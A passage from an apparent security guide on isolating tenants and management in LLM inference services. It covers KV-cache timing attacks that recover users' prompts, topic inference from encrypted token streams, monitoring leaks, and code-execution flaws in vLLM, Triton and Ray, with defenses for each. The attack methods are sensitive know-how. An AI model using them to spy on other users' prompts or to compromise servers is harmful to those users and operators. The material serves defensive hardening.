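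The timing signal was good but imperfect, with an average precision of around 0.8 for most services (a perfect detector scores 1). Precision was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell to chance as prompts became very short. Timing can also miss a cache completely. DeepSeek's responses reported how many tokens came from its cache, but Gu and colleagues couldn't detect any difference in speed. A timing test that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that customers' caches are separate.

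A cache match only confirms a guess about someone's prompt, which reveals much less than reading it. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time but failed because they couldn't reliably detect a single additional matching token, and each attempt added their own text to the cache, which spoiled repeated measurements.

### Recovering whole prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did recover prompts in *I Know What You Asked*, but under more favorable conditions. They ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their own server with a single A100 GPU. The engine, SGLang, prioritized requests with the longest cached match, so a correct guess changed the order of the replies, which is easier to observe than a delay of a few milliseconds.

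The reported success rates averaged 99% when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the details a user had filled in, 98% when the attacker knew those details and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. These rates count partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts, or 81%. It did much worse on fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace, where it fully recovered 56 of 180.

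The attack is far more worrying when the attacker knows the prompt's template. The researchers needed 60 requests in total to recover the gender, age, weight and height in one health prompt whose template they knew. When they didn't know the template, they needed an average of about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses per prompt, depending on the type of prompt, plus filler requests. Users of the same application often share a template, and the details they add are usually the private part.

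The attack also needs the victim's prompt to stay in memory. It recovered less of each prompt once more than 200 simulated users were active, even though together they sent fewer than one request per second. In a large service, the attacker's guesses might go to a different GPU from the victim's prompt. The attack is therefore more likely to work on a lightly used server shared by people in one company than on a busy public service. Rate limits also hinder the attack because it needs many guesses.

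### Why hiding the time saved doesn't work

Gu and colleagues suggest one possible defense, in which the operator delays every reply that uses the cache until it takes as long as one that doesn't. Customers would lose the faster replies, but the operator would still save GPU time.

Sun and Xiao show that delaying the reply to a matching request leaves most of the leak open. An engine doesn't idle while requests are waiting, so time saved on one request lets all the requests behind it start sooner. In one test, 16 requests queued behind a 1,024-token match each finished 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier. If the attacker sent some of those requests, delaying the matching reply doesn't hide the time saved.

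They measured the leak as an "advantage", the attacker's chance of answering "cached" when a text is cached minus the chance of doing so when it isn't. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. With recorded production traffic using up to half the server's capacity, a single reading for a text of 256 tokens or more scored at least 0.98. Delaying only the matching reply still left an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99.

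Even with an advantage of 0.98, the share of positive answers that are correct depends on how many of the guesses are in the cache. By the researchers' cautious estimate, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one guess in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14% if one in 1,000 is. The method therefore works well for confirming a specific suspicion but poorly for searching through thousands of unlikely texts.

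Random delays would have to be very long. On an idle server, they had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to reduce the advantage to 0.1. Spreading requests among servers without regard to their caches helps more. With four servers, the advantage from one reading was 0.11 or less, because the request usually reached the wrong server. But honest customers' requests miss the cache just as often, so the operator loses most of the benefit of caching.

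Sun and Xiao also prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If customers can benefit from text others have cached, they can also detect it, and the most they can benefit is proportional to the leakage the operator allows. If nothing leaks, only the operator can keep the savings. Disguising cache use therefore can't make sharing among strangers both useful to them and private, so the operator has to decide who may share a cache.

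### Giving each tenant a separate cache key

A salt separates tenants' caches by adding an extra value to the first block's hash. Each hash depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes the hash of every block in the prompt. Two tenants with different salts can't reuse each other's cached blocks, even if they send identical text. vLLM accepts a salt with each request.

The gateway should set the salt after checking the customer's key, and discard any salt the customer sends. Otherwise an attacker who learned another tenant's salt could use it to get into that tenant's cache. The engines should also refuse requests that don't come through the gateway.

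Salting works only if the gateway can distinguish one tenant from another. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this with OpenRouter, which forwards its users' requests to many model providers. In late 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept separate accounts' caches apart when Fahey used them directly. But OpenRouter normally sends its users' requests under its own account, so they all appeared to the providers to come from one customer.

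Fahey detected cache sharing between different OpenRouter users at all three providers. Groq reported cached tokens in every such test and OpenAI in 4.8% of them. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys. Fahey reported the sharing to OpenRouter in November 2025, and the company acknowledged the report.

A service whose customers include resellers should let them pass along an identifier for each of their users, and should include that identifier in the salt. The same applies to a company whose legal department and interns share an account. The service needs these identifiers from its customers because only the reseller or the company knows where the boundaries between its users are.

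### What separate caches cost

Researchers disagree about how much reuse is lost when users have separate caches. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. *CachePrune* (2026) claims that ending sharing between users removes most of the efficiency gains. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that their system, which shares only entries it classifies as safe, achieved up to 2.66 times the throughput of systems with isolated caches.

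They could all be right, because the extra GPU time that separate caches require depends on how often each tenant repeats itself. Suppose a service receives 1,200 requests an hour, all beginning with the same 1,024 tokens of instructions. Each match saves 68 milliseconds of GPU time, and the engine discards every entry an hour after storing it. With a shared cache, the engine computes the instructions only for the first request in the hour. Reusing them for the other 1,199 saves 82 seconds of GPU time. The table shows what happens with separate caches.

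| | 20 tenants, 60 requests each | 200 tenants, 6 requests each | 1,200 tenants, 1 request each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that reuse the instructions | 1,180 | 1,000 | 0 |
| GPU time saved per hour | 80 seconds | 68 seconds | None |
| Memory for all the copies | 20,480 tokens | 204,800 tokens | 1.2 million tokens |

With 20 busy tenants, isolation adds almost no overhead. With 200, the lost GPU time is still small, but the copies would not fit in the 180,000-token cache of the 48 GB card from the earlier examples. The engine would have to discard many copies before their tenants returned, so the actual saving would be well below 68 seconds. With 1,200 occasional users, the benefit disappears.

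An operator can avoid most of this extra computation by sharing the cached instructions and starting the salt where each customer's own text begins. Sun and Xiao propose a system called KVGov that can do this. Other customers could still detect that someone had recently used the instructions. This reveals nothing if every request includes the same instructions, but if the service has separate instructions for medical and legal questions, it reveals which kind someone recently asked.

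Sharing the cached text of public documents can leak private information by revealing which passages a user's question retrieved. Sun and Xiao tested this on a system that answered questions by first retrieving passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question tried to pick which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% by chance.

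Systems that separate sensitive cache entries from harmless ones depend on classifying them correctly, and can also leak information through their own records. One such system, CacheSolidarity, marks blocks after a second tenant uses them and limits later reuse. In tests by Sun and Xiao, an attacker could detect those marks with an advantage of at least 0.97. A separate salt for each tenant is the better default because it is simpler and doesn't require the operator to judge what is sensitive.

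Plane separation has no effect on any of this, because the cache and everyone who uses it are in the data plane.

### Signals from a shared GPU

Customers of one engine still share hardware even when their cache keys are separate, so they can estimate the engine's total memory use from the gaps between tokens, as the section on exhausting shared accelerators described.

The GPU's clock speed can also leak information. Sun and Xiao tried to hide cache matches by releasing results on a fixed schedule and leaving the GPU idle for the time saved. The GPU ran faster after the idle period, and the next five steps took about 45 milliseconds less. When the schedule allowed 2% of slack, some steps still missed their deadlines, and an observer could tell cache matches from misses with an advantage of 0.55. These results come from a small benchmark that ran the main calculations of an 8-billion-parameter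 model, not from a working service.

MIG should remove the memory-bandwidth signal between partitions. But the whole card slows down when it reaches its power limit, so a customer could time their own code in one partition to detect when other partitions are busy. An operator can weaken this signal by fixing the clock at a speed the card can sustain under full load, which gives up some performance when the load is light.

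Partitions also share the last level of the TLB, which stores recent translations of memory addresses. If one program's translations push out another's, the second program's next accesses take longer. A program could in principle time its own accesses to estimate how much memory another program has been using, and perhaps which parts.

Two programs that cooperate can use a shared TLB as a covert channel, a hidden way to pass messages. One accesses a lot of memory to send a 1 and very little to send a 0. Spying on a tenant that isn't cooperating is much harder. A standard language model reads all its weights at each decode step, whatever the prompt, so its memory accesses are much the same for different texts of the same length. An attacker would probably learn the length of a request and when a customer is active before learning any of the words.

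Mixture-of-experts models deserve more caution because they use different parts of their weights for different tokens, which makes their memory accesses depend partly on the text. Sun and Xiao exclude these models from their proofs because a prompt's content can also change how long a step takes.

An attacker must run code on the same card to use the TLB and clock signals between partitions. Customers of a service that accepts only prompts can't do this, but an intruder who took over an engine in one partition could. Giving each customer a whole GPU removes both signals, although customers sharing a machine could still notice each other's large transfers over PCIe.

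Moving the control plane elsewhere does not reduce these signals unless management software was using the GPU. Most services that sell access by the prompt should adopt per-tenant cache keys before hardware measures, because the evidence for cache leaks is much stronger and the fix is cheaper.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who isn't a customer can still learn about a conversation. The standard encryption for web traffic hides the words in a reply, but it does not hide the length of each message because it adds a nearly constant amount to each one. A service that sends each token as soon as it is ready therefore reveals the sequence of token lengths and the time between tokens. An internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can record both.

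*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether these patterns reveal the topic of a conversation. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one about 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Then they trained classifiers to recognize the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages.

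The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, while guessing would score about 50%. Message sizes alone were enough to reach that score for most of these 17 models. The best classifier scored between 82% and 84% for Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

Real surveillance would be harder, because very few conversations are about any one topic. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that an observer could find 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering without any false alarms when there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one.

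That projection has weak support. The published percentages fit a test with only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. Such a test is quite likely to show no false alarms even if the true rate is one in 2,300. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about four false alarms, and if an observer caught a fifth of the target conversations, about 4% of that observer's alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they note that real attackers could do better by collecting more data or watching one person over many conversations.

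### Padding and batching

Services can add random text to each message so that its size no longer matches that of the token inside. McDonald and Bar Or found that this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini. They think attacks on padded traffic are probably not practical with current methods. Even a modest drop in score can matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main test, the same model scored 93.4% without padding, and only 2.3% of alarms were projected to be correct for an observer trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations.

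Sending several tokens together hides each token's length and leaves fewer gaps to measure. In simulations, groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, however, the score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. The score was still about 99% for two of Alibaba's Qwen models that already sent more than four tokens at a time, so an operator should measure the effect on its own service.

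Adding fake messages at random moments lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 98.1% to 93.3%. It doesn't delay any tokens, but it typically doubles or triples the traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. Some other providers declined to make changes or never replied. All the main measurements predate these fixes, so they don't show how exposed those services are today.

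Padding combined with batching is a sensible default for a service that streams replies. Sending fixed-size messages at a fixed rate would hide much more, but it would use more bandwidth and slow the replies down. A customer with especially sensitive questions could ask for the whole answer at once, which would expose only its total length and the time it took.

Separating the planes doesn't stop this attack, because the observer is outside the service. But network monitoring inside the service can record the same message sizes and times. If an operator stores those records in the control plane, anyone who can read them could try the same classification, and would also have the customer's account number. Totals per connection are enough for most network troubleshooting and reveal much less than a record of every message.

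### Leaks through monitoring data

Monitoring is the one place where separating the planes directly affects what leaks. Inference engines and the machines they run on produce detailed measurements of customers' work, which usually leave the data plane for use in dashboards, alerts and billing.

Some services give customers the measurements directly. Gu and colleagues found the server's own processing time in the responses of more than half the APIs they tested, often in undocumented fields. These times exclude internet delays, so they are more useful to an attacker. Using them, the researchers identified cached prompts on Replicate with an average precision of 1.00. In Fahey's tests of Groq through OpenRouter, timing didn't pass the detection threshold, but a field that counted cached tokens revealed cache sharing every time.

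An operator can remove server timings from replies. Removing the count of cached tokens is harder, because customers may get a discount on them. OpenAI, for example, charges 90% less for cached input on its recent models, so a bill would still reveal the count. Once each tenant has a separate cache, the count describes only that tenant's own reuse and is safe to report.

Inside the service, the most revealing data may be the messages sent to routers listing which blocks each engine has cached. If those messages identify blocks by hashes of the text alone, anyone who reads them can check whether a particular text is cached, without having to time requests. Including a secret per-tenant salt in each hash prevents this. The messages should also go only to the routers, since dashboards don't need them.

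Even a simple count can identify one person's request. Suppose an engine publishes the total number of prompt tokens it has processed, and the monitoring system reads that total every second. If only one request arrives between readings and the total rises by 3,412, the monitoring database now contains the exact length of that prompt. Someone who also has a record of who was connected could use the length to work out which of several known documents a customer submitted.

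Aggregation hides the length of a single request when enough requests contribute to the total. If 100 requests arrive in a minute and their lengths typically vary by 500 tokens, the total varies by about 5,000 tokens from one minute to the next. When traffic is low, a minute may contain only one request, so the operator can set a minimum, such as 20 tenants, and combine minutes until the total includes that many. A tenant that sends most of the traffic will still be visible and may need separate engines or tighter limits on who can see the data.

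Rounding and slower readings also reduce what each measurement reveals, but they don't eliminate the leak. A small change can still push a value across a rounding boundary. Sun and Xiao point out the same weakness in a defense that holds replies until fixed moments, since a small time saving can move a reply to an earlier moment. Someone who sees many readings can average out random noise.

The endpoint picker still needs fresh, detailed measurements, but it can read them directly from the engines, so they don't have to leave the data plane. The control plane can receive summaries once a minute, which is enough for dashboards and capacity planning. An autoscaler that needs faster data can receive a queue total without any customer's details.

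Performance counters, a processor's tallies of events such as memory reads and completed instructions, need more care. A program that can read them can measure the hardware's activity directly, while a customer can only infer it from delays. When Wang and colleagues profiled a GPU, for example, the operation that reads the KV cache took longer as total cache use rose, while operations limited by computing speed took about the same time. Engineers should do detailed profiling on machines without customer traffic and limit routine monitoring to the few counters it needs.

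If the monitoring database and dashboards run on separate machines, someone who breaks into them gets only the summaries. The intruder can't read prompts in the GPU machine's memory or time processor caches shared with the engine. But if the agent on the GPU machine sends every request's length and timing, the leak moves to the monitoring machines, where more people may have access to the data.

A program on the GPU machine still has to collect the measurements. It should combine them first, then send reports of a fixed size at fixed intervals so that the monitoring traffic doesn't reveal how busy the machine is.

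The control plane's actions can leak information too. If a service removes every copy of an idle model, a customer who gets a fast reply from a rarely used model can infer that someone else used it recently. Keeping one copy running removes that signal.

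## Restricting who and what can manage the inference machines

Some inference engines accept prompts and management commands at the same network address. Anyone who can send such an engine a prompt may also be able to pause it or change its model, even if the operator runs the control plane on separate machines.

Inference machines often hold credentials for the control plane. If one of these credentials works across the whole cluster, an intruder who takes over a single engine can use it to manage all the others. Running the control plane on separate hardware doesn't prevent this, because the intruder's commands arrive with valid credentials.

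### Management commands on the request port

An operator can set an API key on vLLM's web server, but according to vLLM's *Security*, the key protects only addresses that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference. The server answers requests to many other addresses without a key. One pauses all generation, another aborts running requests, and a third updates the model's weights. The address /invocations runs the model, so a customer who can reach it can use the model without a key and probably without being billed.

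The guide lists the address /inference/v1/generate both as protected and as a way around the key. An operator can find out which is correct by sending it a request without a key.

Even where the key works, it doesn't distinguish customers from administrators. For example, vLLM can load an adapter, a small set of changes to a model's weights, while the engine is running. The only credential this requires is the key. vLLM leaves the feature off by default and advises operators to limit it to trusted administrators.

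A development mode adds an address through which callers can run any method inside the engine. This mode should never be on in production, but someone investigating a slow engine might turn it on and forget to turn it off, so the deployment system should refuse to start a production engine with that setting.

An ordinary firewall can't separate these commands from prompts, because it filters by port and both use the same one. vLLM recommends a proxy that passes only requests to API endpoints on an allowlist, and the gateway can serve as this proxy. An allowlist is safer than a blocklist because a new version or plugin may add endpoints that the blocklist doesn't cover. The engine must also refuse connections that don't come from the gateway, or an intruder elsewhere on the network can bypass it.

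vLLM has an optional second interface, gRPC, on its own port, which a firewall can block. It has no authentication or encryption, and its control service can pause the engine or put it to sleep. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a flaw that let a remote client crash an engine worker through this interface, which cut off every customer until the worker restarted. An operator who doesn't need gRPC should leave it off.

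### Requests that borrow the engine's network access

Some requests include the web address of an image, which the engine downloads. A hostile customer can instead supply an address inside the operator's network, causing the engine to connect to a system that the customer cannot reach directly. A likely target is the cloud's metadata service, which gives each machine its settings and often its credentials.

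vLLM can restrict downloads to listed domains. It can also refuse redirects, which might otherwise lead from a permitted domain to a forbidden address. A firewall rule that stops the engine from opening connections to the metadata service or the management network would still work if someone made a mistake in the list of domains.

### Loading a model can mean running code

NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* covers Triton, a server that runs models from many AI frameworks. Triton's backends, the components that run each kind of model, may execute code that comes with the model. Triton doesn't confine this code, so the code can use any files, credentials and network access available to the process it runs in. Anyone allowed to add a model can therefore run programs on the machine.

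For this reason, Triton by default loads its models at startup and accepts no changes afterward. An operator can instead let administrators load and unload models by command, or have Triton poll a folder for changes. The default is rarely a burden for a large language model, because starting an engine takes a while anyway. It is less convenient on a server with 50 small models, where changing one means restarting all of them. In that case, commands are better than polling, because Triton can require a shared secret for them, while anyone who can write to a polled folder can change the models.

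vLLM has a similar weakness in its cache folders. It loads compiled files from them without checking their integrity, and some of the formats can execute code. Storing those files centrally makes restarts faster, as Kim and colleagues found, but anyone who can change the shared copies may be able to run code on every engine that uses them. Only the system that builds the files should be able to write them.

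The operator's settings may not stop an inference engine from running code supplied with a model. vLLM has an option that forbids this, but NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* reports that two of vLLM's model files ignored it. An engine should load models only from a store that the operator controls, and someone should review any code before it enters that store.

### The same flaw in several engines

When one model runs on several machines, the workers exchange messages constantly. vLLM handles part of this communication with PyTorch's distributed software, which sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. One component of that software listens on every network interface by default, even when the whole engine runs on a single machine.

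Unsafe message handling makes open connections like these much more dangerous. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw that the company first noticed in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. The software received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and unpacked them with pickle, Python's standard tool for turning stored data back into objects. Pickle can execute code while it unpacks a message. The software didn't check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the machine.

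Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied it from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

The projects fixed it in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with the plain-text format JSON in October 2024. In May 2025, vLLM switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw, and NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on each message. Modular switched to a safer format in June. When Oligo Security published its account, SGLang had only partly fixed the flaw, and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

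Oligo Security, which sells a product that detects such attacks, also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers, but many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total doesn't show how many inference engines were exposed. The copied code is much firmer evidence. A fix in the original project doesn't repair the copies, so an operator who runs two engines has to check both.

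Keeping worker traffic on a private network would have protected engines from outsiders even before anyone knew about the flaw. But if all the workers in a cluster share that network, an intruder who controls one worker can attack every engine. Each engine's workers should therefore be able to connect only to one another.

### How an error message exposed Triton

Researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to take over a Triton server through its ordinary request interface. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that Triton passes data between two of its processes through a region of shared memory with a secret name. An oversized request triggered an error message that included that name.

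Triton also lets programs on the same machine register shared memory, so they don't have to send large inputs over the network. It didn't check whether a region belonged to the customer or to Triton. An attacker could register Triton's internal region and then read and change it through normal requests. Wiz says this could lead to full control of the server but didn't publish the final step.

NVIDIA fixed the flaws on August 4, 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported them. A remote customer has no legitimate use for memory on the server, so a gateway that passed only prompts would have blocked the registration step. A gateway can also replace detailed error messages with generic ones and keep the details for the operator.

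That precaution would have helped with a later vLLM flaw too. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an invalid image that made vLLM return an error containing a memory address. The address made a second flaw, in an image decoder, much easier to exploit, and the two together could let an attacker run code. The attacker didn't need a management interface, so the only remaining protection is to limit what an intruder on that machine can do next.

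### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework that distributes Python programs across a cluster, and vLLM can use it to run a model on several machines. Ray's job interface accepts programs and runs them. For years it did this without authenticating the sender, which researchers reported as a vulnerability in 2023.

Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disagreed. Its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argued that running other people's code is Ray's purpose and that the security boundary lies outside the cluster. Anyscale fixed four of the five reported bugs but not the missing authentication. It worried that users would rely on a login and neglect to secure their networks, but it promised to add authentication eventually. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* still marks the vulnerability as disputed.

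*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports that attackers took over Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and steal data while the dispute was unresolved. They did so first in a campaign that Oligo Security disclosed in March 2024, and again in November 2025. In the second campaign, they used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. The campaign was still active in June 2026, according to a talk at a conference held by the security organization OWASP (2026).

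Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand. Some are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised, so the number of real victims is unknown.

Anyscale was right that a login can't separate people who are all allowed to run code on the same cluster. Ray's *Security* tells operators to use separate clusters for workloads that need isolation. But an unprotected default is a poor choice for software that people often expose by mistake, and Ray is changing it. Ray has offered token authentication since version 2.52.0. Version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, although a cluster started by hand without a token still runs unprotected, with a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters.

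The token is still a weak credential. Every machine and user shares the same one, it doesn't expire, and Ray stores it unencrypted by default. An intruder who copies it can use it from any machine that can reach the cluster, until someone restarts the cluster with a new token. On Kubernetes, an operator can instead grant each user access through Kubernetes' own permission system.

A newer Ray vulnerability weakens the argument for relying on a trusted network. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI* reports that on August 17, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed attacks using the vulnerability and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Attackers can reach it through an ordinary web browser, so blocking outside computers isn't enough if an engineer's laptop inside the trusted network can connect to Ray.

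Some vendors now build the network protections into their platforms. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* says that OpenShift AI automatically gives every Ray cluster created there a controlled network environment, including network isolation and encrypted connections with certificates on both sides. This is more reliable than expecting each team to follow a security guide.

### Which versions to replace

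Engines need frequent security updates. In May, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) told Triton users to install version 26.03. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) counts eight flaws in that announcement, including one that allows authentication bypass. AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) covers more flaws, some of which could let an attacker run code. The table gives the versions for vulnerabilities with a clear range.

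| Software and flaw | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Triton, shared memory (2025) | Before 25.07 | 25.07, for both the server and its Python backend |
| Triton, authentication bypass (May 2026) | Before 26.03 | 26.03 |
| Triton, file paths that lead to code execution (August 2026) | Before 26.06 | 26.06 |
| vLLM, invalid images (2026) | 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM, ignored ban on model code (2026) | 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0 | 0.18.0 |
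| Ray, unauthenticated jobs (2023) | The record names 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, but later versions also accept jobs without a login unless someone turns on authentication | Token authentication, from 2.52.0 |
| Ray, attack through a browser (2025) | Before 2.52.0 | 2.52.0 |

Even the Triton version from August may be out of date. On September 9, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed versions up to 26.06 as affected. Operators who have to restart engines for each update will delay updates unless they have enough spare engines to keep the service running.

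### Credentials that work on one machine

An operator should assume that an intruder will eventually control some inference machine, and should check what that machine's credentials would allow. An engine that only answers prompts doesn't need access to the Kubernetes API server, but Kubernetes gives every pod a credential for it by default, so the operator has to turn off that default. A Dynamo worker that registers itself through Kubernetes does need a credential, but only to manage its own records.

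Agents that run on every node need the closest permission review. If a monitoring agent runs on 500 machines under one account that can read every password in the cluster, an intruder on any of those machines gets all the passwords. If each agent can read only its own machine's data, the same break-in exposes only that machine's data.

Credentials can also spread unintentionally. When vLLM runs across several machines with a recent version of its Ray support, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers. These may include passwords for cloud storage or internal services that the operator meant to keep on the front-end machine. Other programs under the same user account on a worker may be able to read them. An operator can list variables that vLLM shouldn't copy, but a new password will still be copied if no one adds it to the list. Keeping passwords out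 of the environment is safer.

A short credential lifetime helps when an intruder copies a credential to another computer, because a one-hour credential stops working there within the hour. It helps much less against an intruder who stays on the machine and receives each new credential just as the legitimate programs do. The operator therefore also needs to give each credential narrow permissions. If management credentials expire during a control-plane outage, the machine should stop accepting new management commands but keep answering customers.

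### A network that carries only commands

Inference machines need up to three kinds of connections, for requests, traffic between workers, and management. Putting each kind on its own network lets the operator set different rules for each. The request network accepts connections only from the gateway. The management network accepts them only from the control plane and doesn't let inference machines connect to each other, so an intruder on one machine can't use this network to reach the others. Emergency access should also go through a management network, preferably one that works even when the cluster is down.

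These can be virtual networks on the same cables, but a network switch or a DPU in Zero Trust mode should enforce the boundary between them, because an intruder with full control of the host can remove the host's own rules.

AWS's Nitro cards never start connections to the control plane, which also makes intrusions easier to notice. On a network where machines constantly connect to the control plane, one more connection is hard to spot. AWS says that if the Nitro Hypervisor ever tried to start a connection to another Nitro component, that would clearly indicate a flaw or a break-in, and the EC2 service would raise an alarm.

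Kubernetes doesn't work this way, because kubelets connect to the API server and keep watches open. An operator can still limit each kubelet to its own node's records and block every other connection from the node to the control plane. A design in which each machine downloads signed configuration files from storage is closer to AWS's. The machine starts the connection, but it can only read from storage and can reject a file with an invalid signature.

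The commands should be few and specific. A machine might accept only commands to start an approved version, stop taking new requests, shut down, and report its health. An intruder who takes over the control plane could still shut everything down, but reading prompts or running an unapproved program would be much harder than through a remote shell, which lets its user type any command. The restriction also means that engineers can't improvise when something unexpected breaks.

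### Keeping agents' code off GPU machines

Many AI agents write and run programs to complete a task. These programs run in a sandbox, which should be on a different machine from the engine. A hostile customer or a web page that the agent has read may have influenced the program, so the operator should treat it as untrusted code.

vLLM can connect models to a demonstration tool that runs Python in a container on Docker, a common container system. The container has no network isolation by default. Code inside may be able to reach the operator's internal network, the cloud's metadata service and the unprotected connections between workers. A container escape would also put it on the GPU machine itself.

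A safer sandbox is a separate virtual machine on an ordinary server, with no credentials and no route to the inference or management networks. If an agent needs the internet, a proxy can limit which sites it visits. The engine only has to exchange text with the sandbox, so running the sandbox on another machine adds little delay compared with the time a model takes to write the program. This also stops the agent's programs from taking CPU time that the engine needs.

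### Keeping the operator out as well

All these measures protect the operator from other people. A customer may also want protection from the operator, or from an employee with too much access.

AWS says that nobody, including its most senior administrators, can log in to the hosts that run Nitro virtual servers or read a virtual server's memory. Maintenance goes through a limited set of logged commands that give no access to customer data. According to AWS's 2026 slides, the software has no shell or interactive debugging interface, and AWS has written these limits into its service terms.

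These limits apply to AWS's employees. A company that rents an AWS server to run a language model can normally log in to its own virtual machine and read its customers' prompts, so those customers still have to trust the company.

Apple tried to remove that second kind of trust with Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too large for a phone or laptop. *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes servers with no remote shell and none of the general-purpose logging that administrators usually depend on. Only types of logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server, so an engineer can't turn on detailed logging during an incident and record prompts by accident.

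A promise like this is useful only if customers can check it, and attestation lets them do so. Hardware in the server measures the software that started and signs a report of the result. Apple publishes a log of the measurements for every production release, and the customer's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose reports match the log can read it. If Apple secretly installed a version that saved prompts, the device should refuse to send anything to it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software to see whether it behaves as Apple says.

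Apple designed the servers, the operating system and the customers' devices, which few other companies can do. Other companies can instead use confidential computing, in which a processor keeps a virtual machine's memory encrypted so that the host can't read it. NVIDIA's H100 can extend this protection to the GPU by blocking outside access to its memory and encrypting data sent between the GPU and the virtual machine.

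In 2024, Microsoft's Azure introduced a confidential inference service that used these GPUs, initially as a preview with a speech-recognition model. The customer encrypts the input before sending it, and a key service releases the decryption key only to virtual machines that pass attestation. The gateways and load balancers that relay the input therefore can't read it.

When encryption prevents those gateways from reading a prompt, they can't count its tokens or match it with a cached prefix. That work has to move inside the protected machines or rely on information the customer agrees to reveal.

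Attestation also shows only which software is running. If that software is a vLLM version with the image flaw, the report will accurately identify the version, but an attacker can still exploit the flaw to get inside the protected memory. A customer needs someone to examine the software on the approved list and remove old versions.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of this hardware. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device from parts that cost less than $1,000, put it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processors they tested encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, so the recordings revealed patterns. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys,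 including ones that Intel processors use for attestation.

An attacker with such a key can sign a false report. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, because a customer's software relies on the processor's report to confirm that the GPU is connected to a genuine protected machine. A dishonest operator could run the model without protection, and the customer's check would still pass.

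Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to prevent such physical attacks. That is consistent with their documentation, but it matters a lot to customers who chose confidential computing because they didn't trust the data center's owner. The attack requires both physical access and administrator control of the machine, so an intruder who gets in only over the network can't use it. It is realistic for the owner of a small data center but harder at a large cloud provider, where the people who handle the hardware often can't log in to it.

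A report signed with a genuine but stolen key looks valid wherever it comes from. To reduce this risk, the customer's software should check that the server belongs to a known provider's fleet, as well as what software it runs. Apple addresses the same risk by inspecting its servers' components during manufacturing and again before they go into use.

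## Testing whether the separation holds

An operator can follow every recommendation so far and still miss a dependency that stops inference when the control plane fails. The most reliable way to find it is to cause the failure on purpose and measure what happens to requests. AWS's *REL12-BP04 Test resiliency using chaos engineering* describes this method, also called fault injection. The operator measures the service's normal behavior, predicts in numbers how it will respond to a fault, causes the fault and compares the result with the prediction. In one of AWS's examples, the prediction is that if 20% of a cluster's nodes go down, 99% of requests will still finish in under 100 milliseconds and alerts will fire within three minutes.

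A service can also pass because the test was too weak to make it fail. To rule that out, the operator needs evidence that the test would have caught the fault.

The table gives a test plan for a fictional service with 200 GPU machines in one data center. The machines form one Kubernetes cluster, and each runs one engine. Normally 99.9% of requests succeed, and the 99th-percentile TTFT is two seconds. The limits are examples that another operator would adjust.

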